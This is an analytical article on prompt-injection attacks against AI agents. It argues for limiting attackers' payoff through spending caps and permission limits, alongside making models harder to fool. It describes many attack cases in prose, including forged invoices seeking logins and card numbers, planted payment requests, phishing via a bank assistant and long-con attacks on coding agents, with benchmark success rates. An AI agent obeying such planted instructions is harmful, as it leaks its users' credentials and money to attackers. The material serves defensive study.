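# Reducing the payoff of attacking AI agents: what crime research predicts

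## What does it mean to make an AI agent a poor target?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, email, code execution or payments. Suppose a furniture workshop uses one as an office assistant. The assistant reads incoming email, holds a company card and can log in to a timber supplier's website to place orders. One morning a thief sends the workshop an email that looks like a routine invoice from the supplier. Below the figures, the thief has added a paragraph meant for any software that reads the email. It says that the supplier has moved to a new ordering system and that the assistant should confirm the account by sending the login and card number to the address below.

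This is usually called prompt injection. An attacker plants text in material an agent reads, written so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. The thief profits only if the assistant obeys and obeying yields something valuable, and the workshop can intervene at either point. Judgment hardening uses training, instructions or filters to help an agent recognise and refuse malicious instructions. Payoff reduction limits what an attacker gains when the agent obeys anyway. An agent is a poor target when an attack on it may work perfectly and still bring in very little, as the forged paragraph would if the card stopped at £50 and a separate program filled in the supplier password, out of the assistant's reach.

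OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a defence that uses both points. It explains the second by comparing the agent to a customer-support worker who can give refunds. The employer gives the worker rules but expects some customers to deceive the worker anyway, so the payment system caps refunds regardless of what the customer says.

### How the instruction gets in, and what it can reach

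An agent works in a loop. It reads some material, reasons about it, acts, and adds the result to a running record that it uses in the next step. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a benchmark study of attacks on web agents, traces the weakness to that record, which mixes the user's instruction with the web content the agent has read. The agent cannot reliably tell which text to follow as an instruction and which to treat only as data. In the workshop example, the owner's request to "deal with this morning's post" and the thief's paragraph end up in the same stream of text.

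The deeper reason is that nothing inside a language model separates instructions from data. As David C points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, a model only ever predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. Programmers found a cure for a similar attack on databases: they pass the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never runs the input as a command. David C thinks prompt injection may never have such a cure, and advises builders to reduce both the likelihood and the impact of an attack.

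The thief only needs somewhere to put text that the assistant will read, and doesn't need an account with the workshop. OpenAI's *Hardening Atlas against prompt injection* lists emails and attachments, calendar invites, shared documents, forums, social media posts and arbitrary web pages as possible places. The text can look harmless. In 2025, outside researchers showed OpenAI an email disguised as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. The email said the reader's assistant had full authorisation to process employee profiles, and told the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to an outside system.

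Much of what the workshop could lose is credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that let whoever holds them act on an account or system. Unlike most other things a thief could get from the agent, a stolen credential keeps working without it. A thief who tricks the assistant into ordering a load of timber has to trick it again to get a second, but one who has the supplier password can log in from anywhere until somebody changes it. Training the assistant after the theft won't stop this. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that thieves can steal agents' keys and tokens when organisations never change them, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. It adds that agents are attractive targets because they collect documents,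 user requests and keys in one place.

The thief can also use the assistant's access without stealing its password. Suppose the forged paragraph tells the assistant to change the delivery address on the next order. The assistant logs in as it does every week, with permissions it properly holds, and the timber goes to a lock-up across town. Security engineers use the term confused deputy for a program that has been tricked into using its legitimate permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. The thief has used borrowed authority, which is the power to act through the agent without taking anything from it. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a larger hypothetical case, in which a procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who gets in through a minor connected tool can alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because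 a trusted agent did the work.

### Situational crime prevention

Criminologists have studied removing the rewards of crime for decades, mostly as part of situational crime prevention, which changes the immediate opportunity for crime instead of the offender. The approach grew out of British government research in the 1960s and 1970s. Researchers studying hostels and training schools for young offenders found that whether a youth ran away or reoffended there seemed to depend more on how the institution operated than on his personality or background. They reasoned that the setting might matter for ordinary crime too.

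*Situational Crime Prevention* (Clarke, 1997), the standard collection of case studies, bases the approach mainly on two theories. Rational choice theory holds that offenders weigh the expected gain against the effort and risk, often hastily and with poor information. Routine activity theory holds that a predatory crime requires a likely offender to meet a suitable target without a capable guardian, such as a watchful neighbour, present.

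In 2003 Clarke and Derek Cornish sorted the practical measures into 25 techniques. The College of Policing's *What is situational crime prevention?* (2022) lists the five aims behind them: increasing the effort, increasing the risk, reducing the rewards, reducing provocations and removing excuses. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention* gives everyday examples. Steering locks increase the effort of stealing a car, burglar alarms increase the risk of breaking into a house, and ink tags on clothes reduce the reward of shoplifting. Separate enclosures for rival football fans remove a provocation, and a sign that reads "Shoplifting is stealing" removes an excuse.

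Three of the aims apply fairly easily to the workshop. Judgment hardening raises the thief's effort, since a plain command no longer works and a better disguise takes longer to write. Monitoring raises the thief's risk. David C notes that attackers will probably need several tries to refine an attack, so failed attempts to use a tool can give them away early. Payoff reduction is another name for the third aim, reducing rewards. Reducing provocations and removing excuses fit less well, because those measures work on someone at the scene, and the thief who wrote the email is not there when the assistant opens it.

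Criminologists have begun to apply these theories to AI agents, though sometimes with the agent as the offender. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tests whether agents take fewer shortcuts after reading a note that a human auditor reviews every file change. In the workshop, the offender is a person and the assistant is closer to a target.

### Five ways to reduce the reward

*Crime Analysis for Problem Solvers in 60 Small Steps* (Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, 2016), a guide for police analysts, explains five techniques for reducing the rewards of crime. The counterparts given here for AI agents are analogies, and the crime figures do not apply to agents.

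The most familiar technique is to conceal targets, as people do when they put cars in garages. British survey data in the guide show 2 car crimes a day for every 100,000 cars in home garages, against 327 for cars left on the street. A garage door is also a lock, so concealment can't explain the whole difference. The workshop could likewise hide from outsiders what its assistant can reach, by leaving out any automatic signature that says software answers the mailbox and by never mentioning a card or a supplier account in replies.

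Removing targets goes further. Once callers had prepaid cards, pay phones no longer needed to store large sums of cash, and thieves had less reason to break them open. For agents, the closest equivalent is withholding access that a task does not need. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) recommends a "logged-out" mode in its Atlas browser for jobs such as holiday research. The workshop's assistant can likewise compare timber prices without logging in, so an attacker who plants an instruction on a price page cannot use it to reach the supplier account.

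A third technique, identifying property, makes stolen goods easier to trace and harder to sell. Cars carry registration and identification numbers partly for this reason. When Illinois began to require registration in 1934, vehicle thefts fell to about 13,000 from 28,000 the year before, although this is a single before-and-after count with no comparison state. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly recommends giving each agent its own identity, with its own keys or certificates. If the workshop assistant's key turns up on an unfamiliar machine, the supplier can tell whose it is and cancel only that key. The technique offers little protection against a confused deputy, because in that case the assistant itself presents the right key.

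Thieves who steal more than they can use need buyers, so police disrupt the markets for stolen goods, for example by checking what passes through pawn shops. The same applies to stolen logins and card numbers. Investigators could act against the sites that trade in them, and card issuers could cancel leaked numbers before anyone resells them. Disrupting markets is the only one of the five techniques that the workshop cannot carry out itself.

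The last of these, denying benefits, lets the theft happen but makes the stolen item useless to the thief. If a thief tampers with an ink tag, it stains the garment so that nobody can wear or sell it. OpenAI describes a mechanism called Safe Url that also acts late, after planted text has persuaded the agent to send something out. If the system detects that information from the conversation is about to go to a third party, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission. In the workshop, the assistant would have obeyed the forged paragraph, but the card number would still not have reached the attacker.

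All five assume that the offender wants something the owner can hide, remove or spoil. But the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing lists excitement, revenge and the respect of peers among the rewards of crime. A lower spending limit will not deter a former employee who wants the assistant to insult the workshop's customers, because that person does not want the card.

### Do remote attackers behave like thieves?

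Suppose the workshop has taken all the precautions it can and the forged email earns nothing. The thief may give up because the reward no longer seems worth the effort, which criminologists call discouragement. Or the thief may rewrite the paragraph so that the assistant diverts an order, or send the original to the joinery down the road. Both would be displacement, a shift of blocked crime to another place, time, target, method or type of offence. The joinery might also benefit from the workshop's precautions if thieves who find nothing to take from several assistants stop targeting assistants altogether. This would be diffusion of benefits, a fall in crime beyond the targets a measure protects.

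Nobody appears to have measured displacement among attacks on AI agents, so for now we can only infer from crime and fraud whether attackers who find less to take will stop, use the agent's permissions instead or go elsewhere. The inference is only as good as the similarity between a person who plants text and a person who breaks into cars, and that similarity has to be tested. Clarke would not assume that even two kinds of burglar are alike. In one British city, burglars after cash and jewellery apparently walked to older houses near the centre, while those after televisions drove to newer suburbs, and the two kinds of burglary needed different precautions.

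One obvious difference is the cost of another attempt. A car thief has to go to each car. *Fake News, Real Crashes* is the title of a 2026 study of software agents that trade shares, and *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) puts the cost of generating a false news item at under one cent, however many agents read it. Each agent misled into buying placed orders worth about $16,000. The attacker's own profit, from trading just ahead of those orders, comes to roughly $10 per agent, an estimate and not a measured result. As a rough sum, the attacker's expected gain is

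*N* × *p* × *G* − *c*

where *N* is the number of agents that read the item, *p* the chance that each one falls for it, *G* the gain from each that does, and *c* the cost of the attempt. Judgment hardening lowers *p* and payoff reduction lowers *G*. Suppose a defence cuts *G* from $10 to 10 cents. If 1,000 agents read the item and one in a hundred falls for it, the attacker still collects a dollar for an outlay of a cent. Few people would commit fraud for a dollar, of course, but what stops them is the value of their own time and the risk of arrest, and the cent leaves both out. How far rewards must fall before attackers lose interest therefore depends on what else they could be doing, which is hard to observe.

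Remote attackers may also never find out that the reward has gone. Even thieves who could see the goods had this problem. Some car radios of the 1980s and 1990s would not play in another car without a code, which made them worthless to steal, yet Clarke reports that thieves kept taking them because they could not always tell which radios had the code. Manufacturers solved the problem by adding a small, constantly blinking light. The workshop's assistant has no such signal, and an attacker who sends the same email to ten thousand addresses would have little reason to look for one.

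## What do attackers gain from AI agents now?

How much the workshop can reduce an attacker's reward depends on what the reward is. Someone who fools its assistant could gain credentials, private data, money, computing time, influence over what the assistant recommends or approves, or the use of its permissions. The attacker can take and keep some of these, while others last only as long as the assistant keeps following the attacker's instructions.

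### Six kinds of gain

A credential is the easiest thing to carry off, and a thief who doesn't want to use it can sell it. Keys to AI models already have a market. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes one forum seller who offered keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and another who advertised cheap access to several models. A thief who got a key by fooling an agent would therefore have somewhere to sell it, although keys leak in many ways and the trade doesn't show that anyone gets them by fooling agents.

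The thief also takes private data away, and the owner has more trouble making it worthless afterwards. The workshop can cancel a stolen password but not its customers' home addresses. The thief usually makes money from the data later, and from somebody else. They might sell the customer list to a rival, threaten to publish it, or write to the customers claiming that a delivery is delayed and will be released for a small fee.

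Money is the most direct gain, though the attacker has to arrange to be the payee, perhaps as a shop, a charity or the holder of a cryptocurrency wallet. The attacker usually keeps a payment once it has cleared. They must use the assistant again for each further payment, so the card's limit and the owner's habit of reading statements restrict the total.

An attacker who steals a model key can use or resell the computing time billed to it. Attackers can also make an agent waste computing time without getting any for themselves. *AI Agents Can Be Tricked Into Burning Cash* (Tech Times, 2026) reports on a study in which researchers raised the cost of a single query by up to 658 times while the agent still finished its task. This benefits only attackers who want the agent's operator to lose money.

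Influence over an agent's output stays with the agent and has value only because a person or another program acts on that output. A timber merchant might want the workshop's assistant to rank it above cheaper rivals. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a more serious case, found while testing the assistant of a European digital bank. A payment of €0.02 with planted text attached could make the assistant show the customer a phishing message, a fraudulent request that looks genuine, inside the bank's own app. Nothing has left the bank at that point. The attacker can exploit the customer's trust in the assistant, but still has to deceive the customer to get any money.

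Use of the assistant's permissions is the broadest kind of gain, covering everything from diverting a delivery to deleting a folder. The attacker can use these permissions only through the assistant, but a single action can produce something the attacker keeps, such as a load of timber. If the assistant is allowed to create logins for new staff, an attacker can get a working login by having it follow one instruction, even if the workshop has hidden every existing password.

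### What people plant on websites

Several groups have searched live websites for planted instructions to learn what attackers ask AI agents to do. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as did Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, draws on the company's own monitoring. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026), from the security company Zscaler, examines two campaigns in detail.

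| Who looked | Where and how | Out of how many | What the method misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Common Crawl: known phrases, then a language model, then human reviewers | 2 to 3 billion pages a month, with no count of malicious pages | Most social media, pages behind logins, email, unusual wording |
| Khodayari and colleagues | About half of the October 2025 Common Crawl: 3,963 phrases, then manual checks | 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts | Pages outside the archive, email, wording outside the list |
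| Unit 42 | Its own telemetry, plus twelve individual cases | Percentages without totals | How common the attacks are |
| Zscaler | Two campaigns, plus a test on 26 models | No sample, so no denominator | How common such pages are |

None of the four confirmed an agent falling for these pages outside a test, so their field counts are counts of attempts.

Most of what Google found was mischief or marketing. Site owners tried to make visiting assistants change their tone, recommend the owner's business, or leave. A small number of pages contained instructions to extract data, and others contained instructions to delete the user's files, but these mostly looked like pranks or experiments by individual site owners. The number of malicious pages grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Without the underlying counts, we can't tell whether that was a rise from 50 pages to 66 or from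 5,000 to 6,600.

Google expects more of these attacks, partly because newer AI systems can do more and are therefore worth more as targets. In the past, even a compromised system often could not carry out the harmful action reliably, so an attacker had less to gain. This explanation is plausible, but a scan of web pages can't test it.

Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 12,075 planted instructions in Common Crawl, on 285 hosts, or about one host in 87,000. In four out of five cases, the site's own operator had put the text there. They found more through two search engines for internet-connected servers, bringing the total to about 15,300. Roughly 4,000 of these instructions were meant to protect the site's content, 3,000 to identify AI visitors and 1,500 to manipulate reputations. The researchers also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages containing such text. Smaller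 models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text, and the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure. An agent making a purchase might behave differently.

In Unit 42's telemetry, the most common aim was to make the AI produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting something past an AI content check (9.5%). Four of the twelve individual cases were attempts to get payment, through a forced subscription, a donation, a pair of running shoes and a $5,000 transfer. Three were meant to gain influence for a fake betting site, a job applicant and a spa, four to disrupt or destroy, and one to get a company's contact data. Unit 42 classifies none of the twelve as an attempt to get a password, so hiding passwords would have done little against them.

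Unit 42 grades severity by what the attacker intended, because it has little information about which attacks work. A page with instructions for an agent to delete a database counts as critical even if every agent ignores them. The most elaborate example was a scam advertisement for military-style glasses. Its page contained 24 attempts to get an AI advertising checker to approve it, but Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a checker in real use.

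Hackread's *Hackers Use Hidden Website Instructions in New Attacks on AI Assistants* describes similar cases found by the security company Forcepoint. Some pages tried to send agents to addresses the page owner had chosen, and one targeted a private administration page.

In the first campaign Zscaler describes, thieves use a page disguised as software documentation to tell visiting agents to buy a licence for $3 by card or about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency. Zscaler built a test agent with a payment tool, no real money and no spending limit, and ran it on 26 models, four of which paid. The £50 limit on the workshop's card would have allowed a $3 payment, so a cap on its own does little against someone who collects small sums from many agents.

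The second campaign aimed at influence. Attackers set up a site posing as DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings, to get agents to present its address as the official one. Two of the 26 models accepted the fake site under some conditions, but none did when they also had the real site for comparison.

Zscaler reports no payment by any agent outside its own test. The cryptocurrency wallet on the licence page had received money, but in larger amounts than the page asked for, possibly from an earlier scheme. Even so, OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an incident monitor entry, includes an AI-written summary that attributes financial losses to the two campaigns. Unit 42 and Zscaler both list the running-shoe site, so anyone who adds up the cases in their reports will count it twice.

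### Losses and the criminal market

There seems to be no reliable figure for how much attackers have earned by fooling AI agents. An article by the security company Darktrace, *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (2026), put the number of documented victims of prompt injection at a handful in May. The thieves who robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October hijacked an AI tool, but this was one step in months of preparation, so the amount they stole does not show how much attackers earn from prompt injection.

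Criminals are selling tools for attacking AI agents. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, from July 2026, describes forum advertisements for tools that plant instructions in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. The samples that Proofpoint examined were designed to steal financial data, spreadsheets and passwords, unlike most of the public web pages. A buyer who charged $3 a time, like the fake licence seller, would need fifty agents to pay each month to cover the subscription. The advertisements show that sellers expect customers, but it is unknown whether those customers make a profit, and Proofpoint still calls the methods experimental.

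The same forums advertise AI tools that help criminals attack other targets. One is MessiahGPT, whose sellers promise malware on request (Cybersecurity Dive, August 2026). A growing trade in such tools would not mean more agents were becoming victims.

### How often agents give way in tests

A customer can also exploit an agent by talking to it, and the gain is easier to see than with planted text. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, tested 100 messages from customers who wanted benefits that policy did not allow, across ten customer-service settings such as airlines, hotels and banks. Five models each replied once to every message. Two language models scored each reply from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 meant the agent had given in.

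Success rates varied widely by setting. Attacks succeeded about 56% of the time against airline agents and 28% against hotel desks, compared with 13% to 17% against banks, car dealers and shopping lines, and roughly 2% to 6% against housing services, healthcare portals and second-hand marketplaces. Rates also varied by model. After adjusting for the setting and the judge, Zhang puts the success rate at 6.5% against Claude Opus 4.1 and 26.5% against DeepSeek v3.2.

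All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may do better or worse. The agents had no tools, so a successful attack produced only a chat reply and moved no money. In a real deployment, the customer would be using borrowed authority, since only the company can grant the refund, and would turn it into money when the refund arrived. The scores measure how often an agent gives in, not how much each concession would cost. An airline that capped its refunds would lose less money even if its agent gave in at the same 56% rate.

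*The Long Con on the Web* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied a slower fraud against coding agents, which can run programs and use business systems as well as write software. An agent looking for help with a task finds a website that gives it correct advice several times before asking for something harmful. The researchers built 56 simulated company environments, one for each combination of eight kinds of work and seven kinds of harm. They tried the attack up to twice in each and counted a success only when the company's server recorded the harmful change.

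| Agent and model | Environments in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 48 of 56 (85.7%) |
| ZCode with GLM-5.3-Flash | 38 of 56 (67.9%) |
| QwenCode with Qwen3.7-Plus | 34 of 56 (60.7%) |

Four existing injection attacks had average success rates of 20% to 32% in the same environments, and a control with no attack produced no harmful changes. Without the early help, the attack on Codex succeeded in 25% of environments instead of 85.7%. One of the seven harms was data theft. Several others, such as granting access, signing for an outside party or deleting files, used the agent's permissions but gave the attacker nothing to take directly.

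These rates are high for current agents, but the attack takes preparation. The fraudster has to know the victim's workflow, what the agent is likely to search for, and which optional feature of the system to exploit. An agent also has to find the site. When Xu and colleagues put only the harmless help pages on the public web, an agent found the right page in 46 of 56 tasks and used it in 43.

The researchers also tested a defence in which the agent had to check that a sensitive action came from the user or a system rule, that the task required it and that the company's permission table allowed it. No attack succeeded against the two agents they tested with this defence, and both still completed every task. However, the checks were part of the agent's instructions, which makes this judgment hardening, and the researchers tested the defence only against the attack it was designed to stop.

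### What different attackers want

Attackers also differ in what they count as a reward. Nobody appears to have tested how each group responds when the payoff shrinks, so the effects described here are inferences from what each group seems to want.

Attackers who want money are the most likely to respond to lower payoffs, because they have costs to cover and other ways to earn. Proofpoint suspects that criminals have been slow to attack agents because deceiving people still works so well. *Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a September 2026 scheme that fits this view, in which criminals tricked people into installing a fake trading agent, which then added password-stealing software. If deceiving people pays better than deceiving agents, even a modest cut in the payoff from attacking agents might deter these criminals.

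Spies want information, and its value to them may have little to do with its market price. Keeping documents out of the agent's reach hinders a spy, but a spending limit does not. Details of the agent itself can also be valuable. Unit 42 points out that an attacker can use a system's private instructions to prepare later attacks.

The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes an example of such a request. Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool returned error messages telling agents to send back the user's login name and email address, along with the agent's task, instructions and tools. Alibaba Cloud called this a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and promised in December to stop sending such prompts. The developer who reported it sent nothing, and there is no sign that any agent complied.

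Promoters are harder to discourage. The spa owner in Unit 42's list wants a glowing review, and an agent that writes reviews has to be able to produce one. If the workshop took away its assistant's card and passwords, the assistant's recommendation would be just as valuable to a timber merchant. The workshop's owner would have to rely less on the recommendation to reduce that value, for instance by checking prices before placing a large order.

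A vandal's reward is the damage itself, so backups and a ban on deleting files reduce both the vandal's reward and the workshop's loss. They would not deter a prankster who only wants the assistant to talk nonsense, or the many site owners who plant text to keep AI visitors away from their pages. Those owners want nothing the workshop has and would be satisfied if its assistant left.

Researchers attack agents to find weaknesses, and publish what they find. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Google pays outside researchers for reporting flaws in its AI products. A researcher can demonstrate a flaw on an agent that holds nothing of value, so removing what thieves could steal from agents should have little effect on how often researchers attack them. A count that combines attacks by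 researchers and thieves could therefore stay level even if reducing the payoff deterred thieves.

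## Why not simply make agents harder to fool?

Judgment hardening has a clear advantage over payoff reduction because it works whatever the attacker wants. If the workshop's assistant ignores a planted paragraph, the thief gets no card number, the spy gets no documents and the vandal deletes no files. The owner doesn't have to guess which of them wrote it. Developers have also made fast progress with hardening. Whether it is worth limiting the payoff as well depends on how well hardening works once attackers adapt to it.

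### How developers harden an agent

Developers can train the model on attacks by planting instructions in the emails and web pages of practice tasks, then rewarding the model for finishing the user's task and ignoring the planted instructions. Writing enough attacks by hand is slow, so some developers automate it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, from August 2026, describes GPT-Red, an attacking model that OpenAI trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other.

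Training can also teach a model to rank instructions by source. The developer's instructions come first and the user's second, and the model should not follow instructions in text that arrives through a tool, such as an email. The workshop's assistant should therefore follow "deal with this morning's post" and treat the thief's paragraph only as something to read. Other defences change the text the model receives. Spotlighting marks untrusted material so that the model can tell where it came from, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that material. Neither gives the model a separate channel for commands, so it still has to determine which text to follow.

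Filters are separate programs that check an agent's inputs or outputs. Anthropic uses probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. Its coding agent, Claude Code, adds a classifier, a model that blocks actions it judges dangerous. Anthropic points out that an attack has to beat both. If each missed one attack in ten and their misses were independent, the pair would miss one in a hundred. But a skilled attacker will look for text that beats both, so the misses may not be independent.

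### Success rates in late 2026

Some of the most detailed recent figures are in Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. They include results from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with several developers and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute. The benchmark draws on public contests, such as the one that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe, in which people write injections against leading models. Gray Swan kept 1,804 attacks that worked on many models and ran them in 37 scenarios in which the attacker tries to leak private data, destroy files, take over a system or trigger a payment.

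| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer | not given | not given | 9.2% |
| Most other developers' models | not given | not given | 24% to 53% |

Fable 5.1's score rests on five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, so a few more would change it noticeably. Most of the successes came when the agent controlled a computer through its screen, where the success rate reached 4.1% after 15 attempts. Anthropic reports only on models that the contestants had not attacked, because contestants tailor their attacks to their targets. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but the table therefore shows how well they resist attacks written for other models.

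According to OpenAI's own August figures, as reported by TechRepublic, planted instructions succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, worked on Sol only about 0.05% of the time. OpenAI measured these rates per attempt, in its own test environments and with different attacks, so they can't be used to rank GPT-5.6 against Fable 5.1. Newer models have since come out. In November, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed the system card for Fable 5.1's successor.

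Developers can fairly say that hardening has cut attackers' success rates sharply. On an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attackers beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026 a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time on a screen-controlling agent running Claude Opus 4.6. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. By July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack had worked on Opus 5 in any of 129 browser scenarios. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who found this resistance more exciting than any of the model's other test scores.

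The tests changed between measurements, so these numbers don't give the exact size of the improvement. In July, Opus 5's rate on Gray Swan's benchmark was 2.0% after 15 attempts. In September, Anthropic gave it as 4.8%, having added 670 new attacks and nine new scenarios to its report and changed some of the test conditions. Zero successes in 129 scenarios also doesn't rule out a true rate of 1%, which would produce the same result about 27% of the time even if the scenarios were a random sample of what browser agents encounter.

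### Attackers who adapt

Testing a model against a fixed list of attacks shows only how it handles those attacks, but a real attacker who fails can change the text and try again. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted in this way, using automated search, trained attacking models and a contest with over 500 people. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

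Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching were among the 12 defences. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as rarely as 1% of the time, but an automated search that adapted to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. Contestants also found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. Some of the other defences are meant to stop users from getting harmful answers out of a model rather than to protect it from planted text, but they failed in much the same way.

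People may not even need to devise the attacks themselves. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) trained a small language model to write attacks, allowing it 260 tries for each pairing of a user's task with an attacker's goal. It succeeded 58% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 23.6% for the best ready-made attack. It also succeeded 21.88% of the time against a model that its developers had trained specifically to resist injection, and on which the ready-made attacks had never worked. The agents often finished the user's task as well, so a victim might not have noticed the attack. The tested models are older and mostly smaller than today's best, and the attacks succeeded only 11.49% of the time against GPT-5-nano.

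Current models also do worse when the attacker has practised. Another test in Anthropic's September system card used an automated attacker from Gray Swan, which had trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. The attacker made 200 attempts in each scenario. At least one attempt worked against Fable 5.1 in 31 scenarios, or in 18 when Anthropic switched on its probes. At least one worked against Claude Sonnet 5 in only 7 scenarios without the probes and 5 with them. Fable 5.1 therefore had the best score on one test and tied for the worst on this one. Gray Swan did not retrain the attacker for Fable 5.1, so an attacker who practised on Fable 5.1 itself might do better still.

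Anthropic replies that real attackers rarely have these advantages, since they don't know the target's set-up and repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. This is a good reply for the workshop, whose thief has never seen its assistant at work, but it is weaker for a popular product, because an attacker can subscribe to the same product, test a thousand emails on a private copy, and send out only one that worked. Anthropic also warns that a single email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it. Attacks with a low success rate per attempt in a laboratory could therefore succeed much more often in a campaign.

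### The attacker's calculation

Suppose an attacker sends planted text once to each of *N* agents. The expected profit is

profit = *N* × *p* × *V* − *F* − *N* × *c*

where *p* is the chance that each agent falls for it and *V* is the gain from each success (the *G* of the simpler sum for false news). *F* is the fixed cost of preparing the campaign, and *c* is now the cost of each attempt.

In a hypothetical campaign against 100,000 agents, the attack succeeds against 1% of them (*p*) and earns $50 each time (*V*). Preparing the text costs $2,000 (*F*), and sending it costs a tenth of a cent per agent (*c*). The attacker takes in $50,000 from 1,000 agents and spends $2,100, for a profit of $47,900.

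| Defence | *p* | *V* | Attacker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | $50 | $47,900 |
| Hardening cuts *p* tenfold | 0.1% | $50 | $2,900 |
| Limits cut *V* tenfold | 1% | $5 | $2,900 |
| Limits cut *V* to $1 | 1% | $1 | −$1,100 |
| Both cut tenfold | 0.1% | $5 | −$1,600 |

In theory, *p* and *V* matter equally, because the attacker's income depends only on their product. The campaign breaks even when it brings in an average of 2.1 cents per agent contacted, whether one agent in a hundred yields $2.10 or one in about 2,400 yields $50. Hardening could produce the same $1,100 loss by cutting *p* fiftyfold, to 0.02%. Because the effects of the two defences multiply, cutting both *p* and *V* tenfold makes the attacker lose money, even though either cut alone would leave a profit.

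So the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer reducing the payoff. Anyone who prefers it has to show that *V* is easier to keep low than *p*, or at least that it is easier to check that *V* is low.

### Keeping the payoff low

An attacker can spend money to raise *p* again. In the example, hardening cuts the profit from $47,900 to $2,900, so it would be worth paying up to $45,000 for a better attack that restores the old success rate. Nasr and colleagues studied whether attackers could break each defence but not how much it would cost, so their results can't show whether $45,000 would be enough.

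Sending more attempts is cheaper. The attack success rate against Fable 5.1 on the Gray Swan benchmark rises from 0.1% with one attempt to 0.7% with ten. If the rate rose the same way in the invented campaign, sending ten different versions to every agent would cost an extra $900 and bring the profit back up to $32,000. The formula leaves out the risk that the extra emails might get the attacker caught.

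A thief cannot raise *V* by spending money on a better email if the limit sits outside the model. The issuer of the workshop's card will refuse a payment of £51 when the limit is £50, however persuasive the email is, because its computer only compares the two amounts. The limit also still applies if the workshop replaces the model behind its assistant, whereas the workshop would have to find out how easily the new model can be fooled.

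The limit is also easier to check, because the owner can just try to spend £51. A tester would need about 7,100 attempts without a single success to show with 95% confidence that *p* is below the break-even rate of 0.042%, and the result would cover only the kinds of attack tested. Fable 5.1 faced almost exactly that many runs on the Gray Swan benchmark, and five attacks succeeded.

This argument holds only for limits that other software enforces, since an agent must use its own judgment to apply a spending rule written into its instructions. Software also has bugs, though a programmer who finds one can usually fix it for good. A more serious weakness is that people can test only the limits they thought to set. A cap on each payment doesn't restrict the number of payments, and a careful owner may still overlook the assistant's permission to create a login or change a delivery address. The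 workshop's *V* would then still be high, even if its card limit worked perfectly.

Limits also make the assistant less useful. With a £50 card, it can't buy £400 of oak unless the owner steps in. Hardening reduces its usefulness less, although a filter that is too strict will block legitimate emails.

The case for putting limits first is therefore strongest where the agent needs little power to do its job and the owner can list everything it is able to do. The argument rests on how the two defences work, and the evidence for it is uneven because researchers have attacked hardening persistently, while the tests described here did not test spending caps and permission limits as hard.

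### Rare victims and rewards other than money

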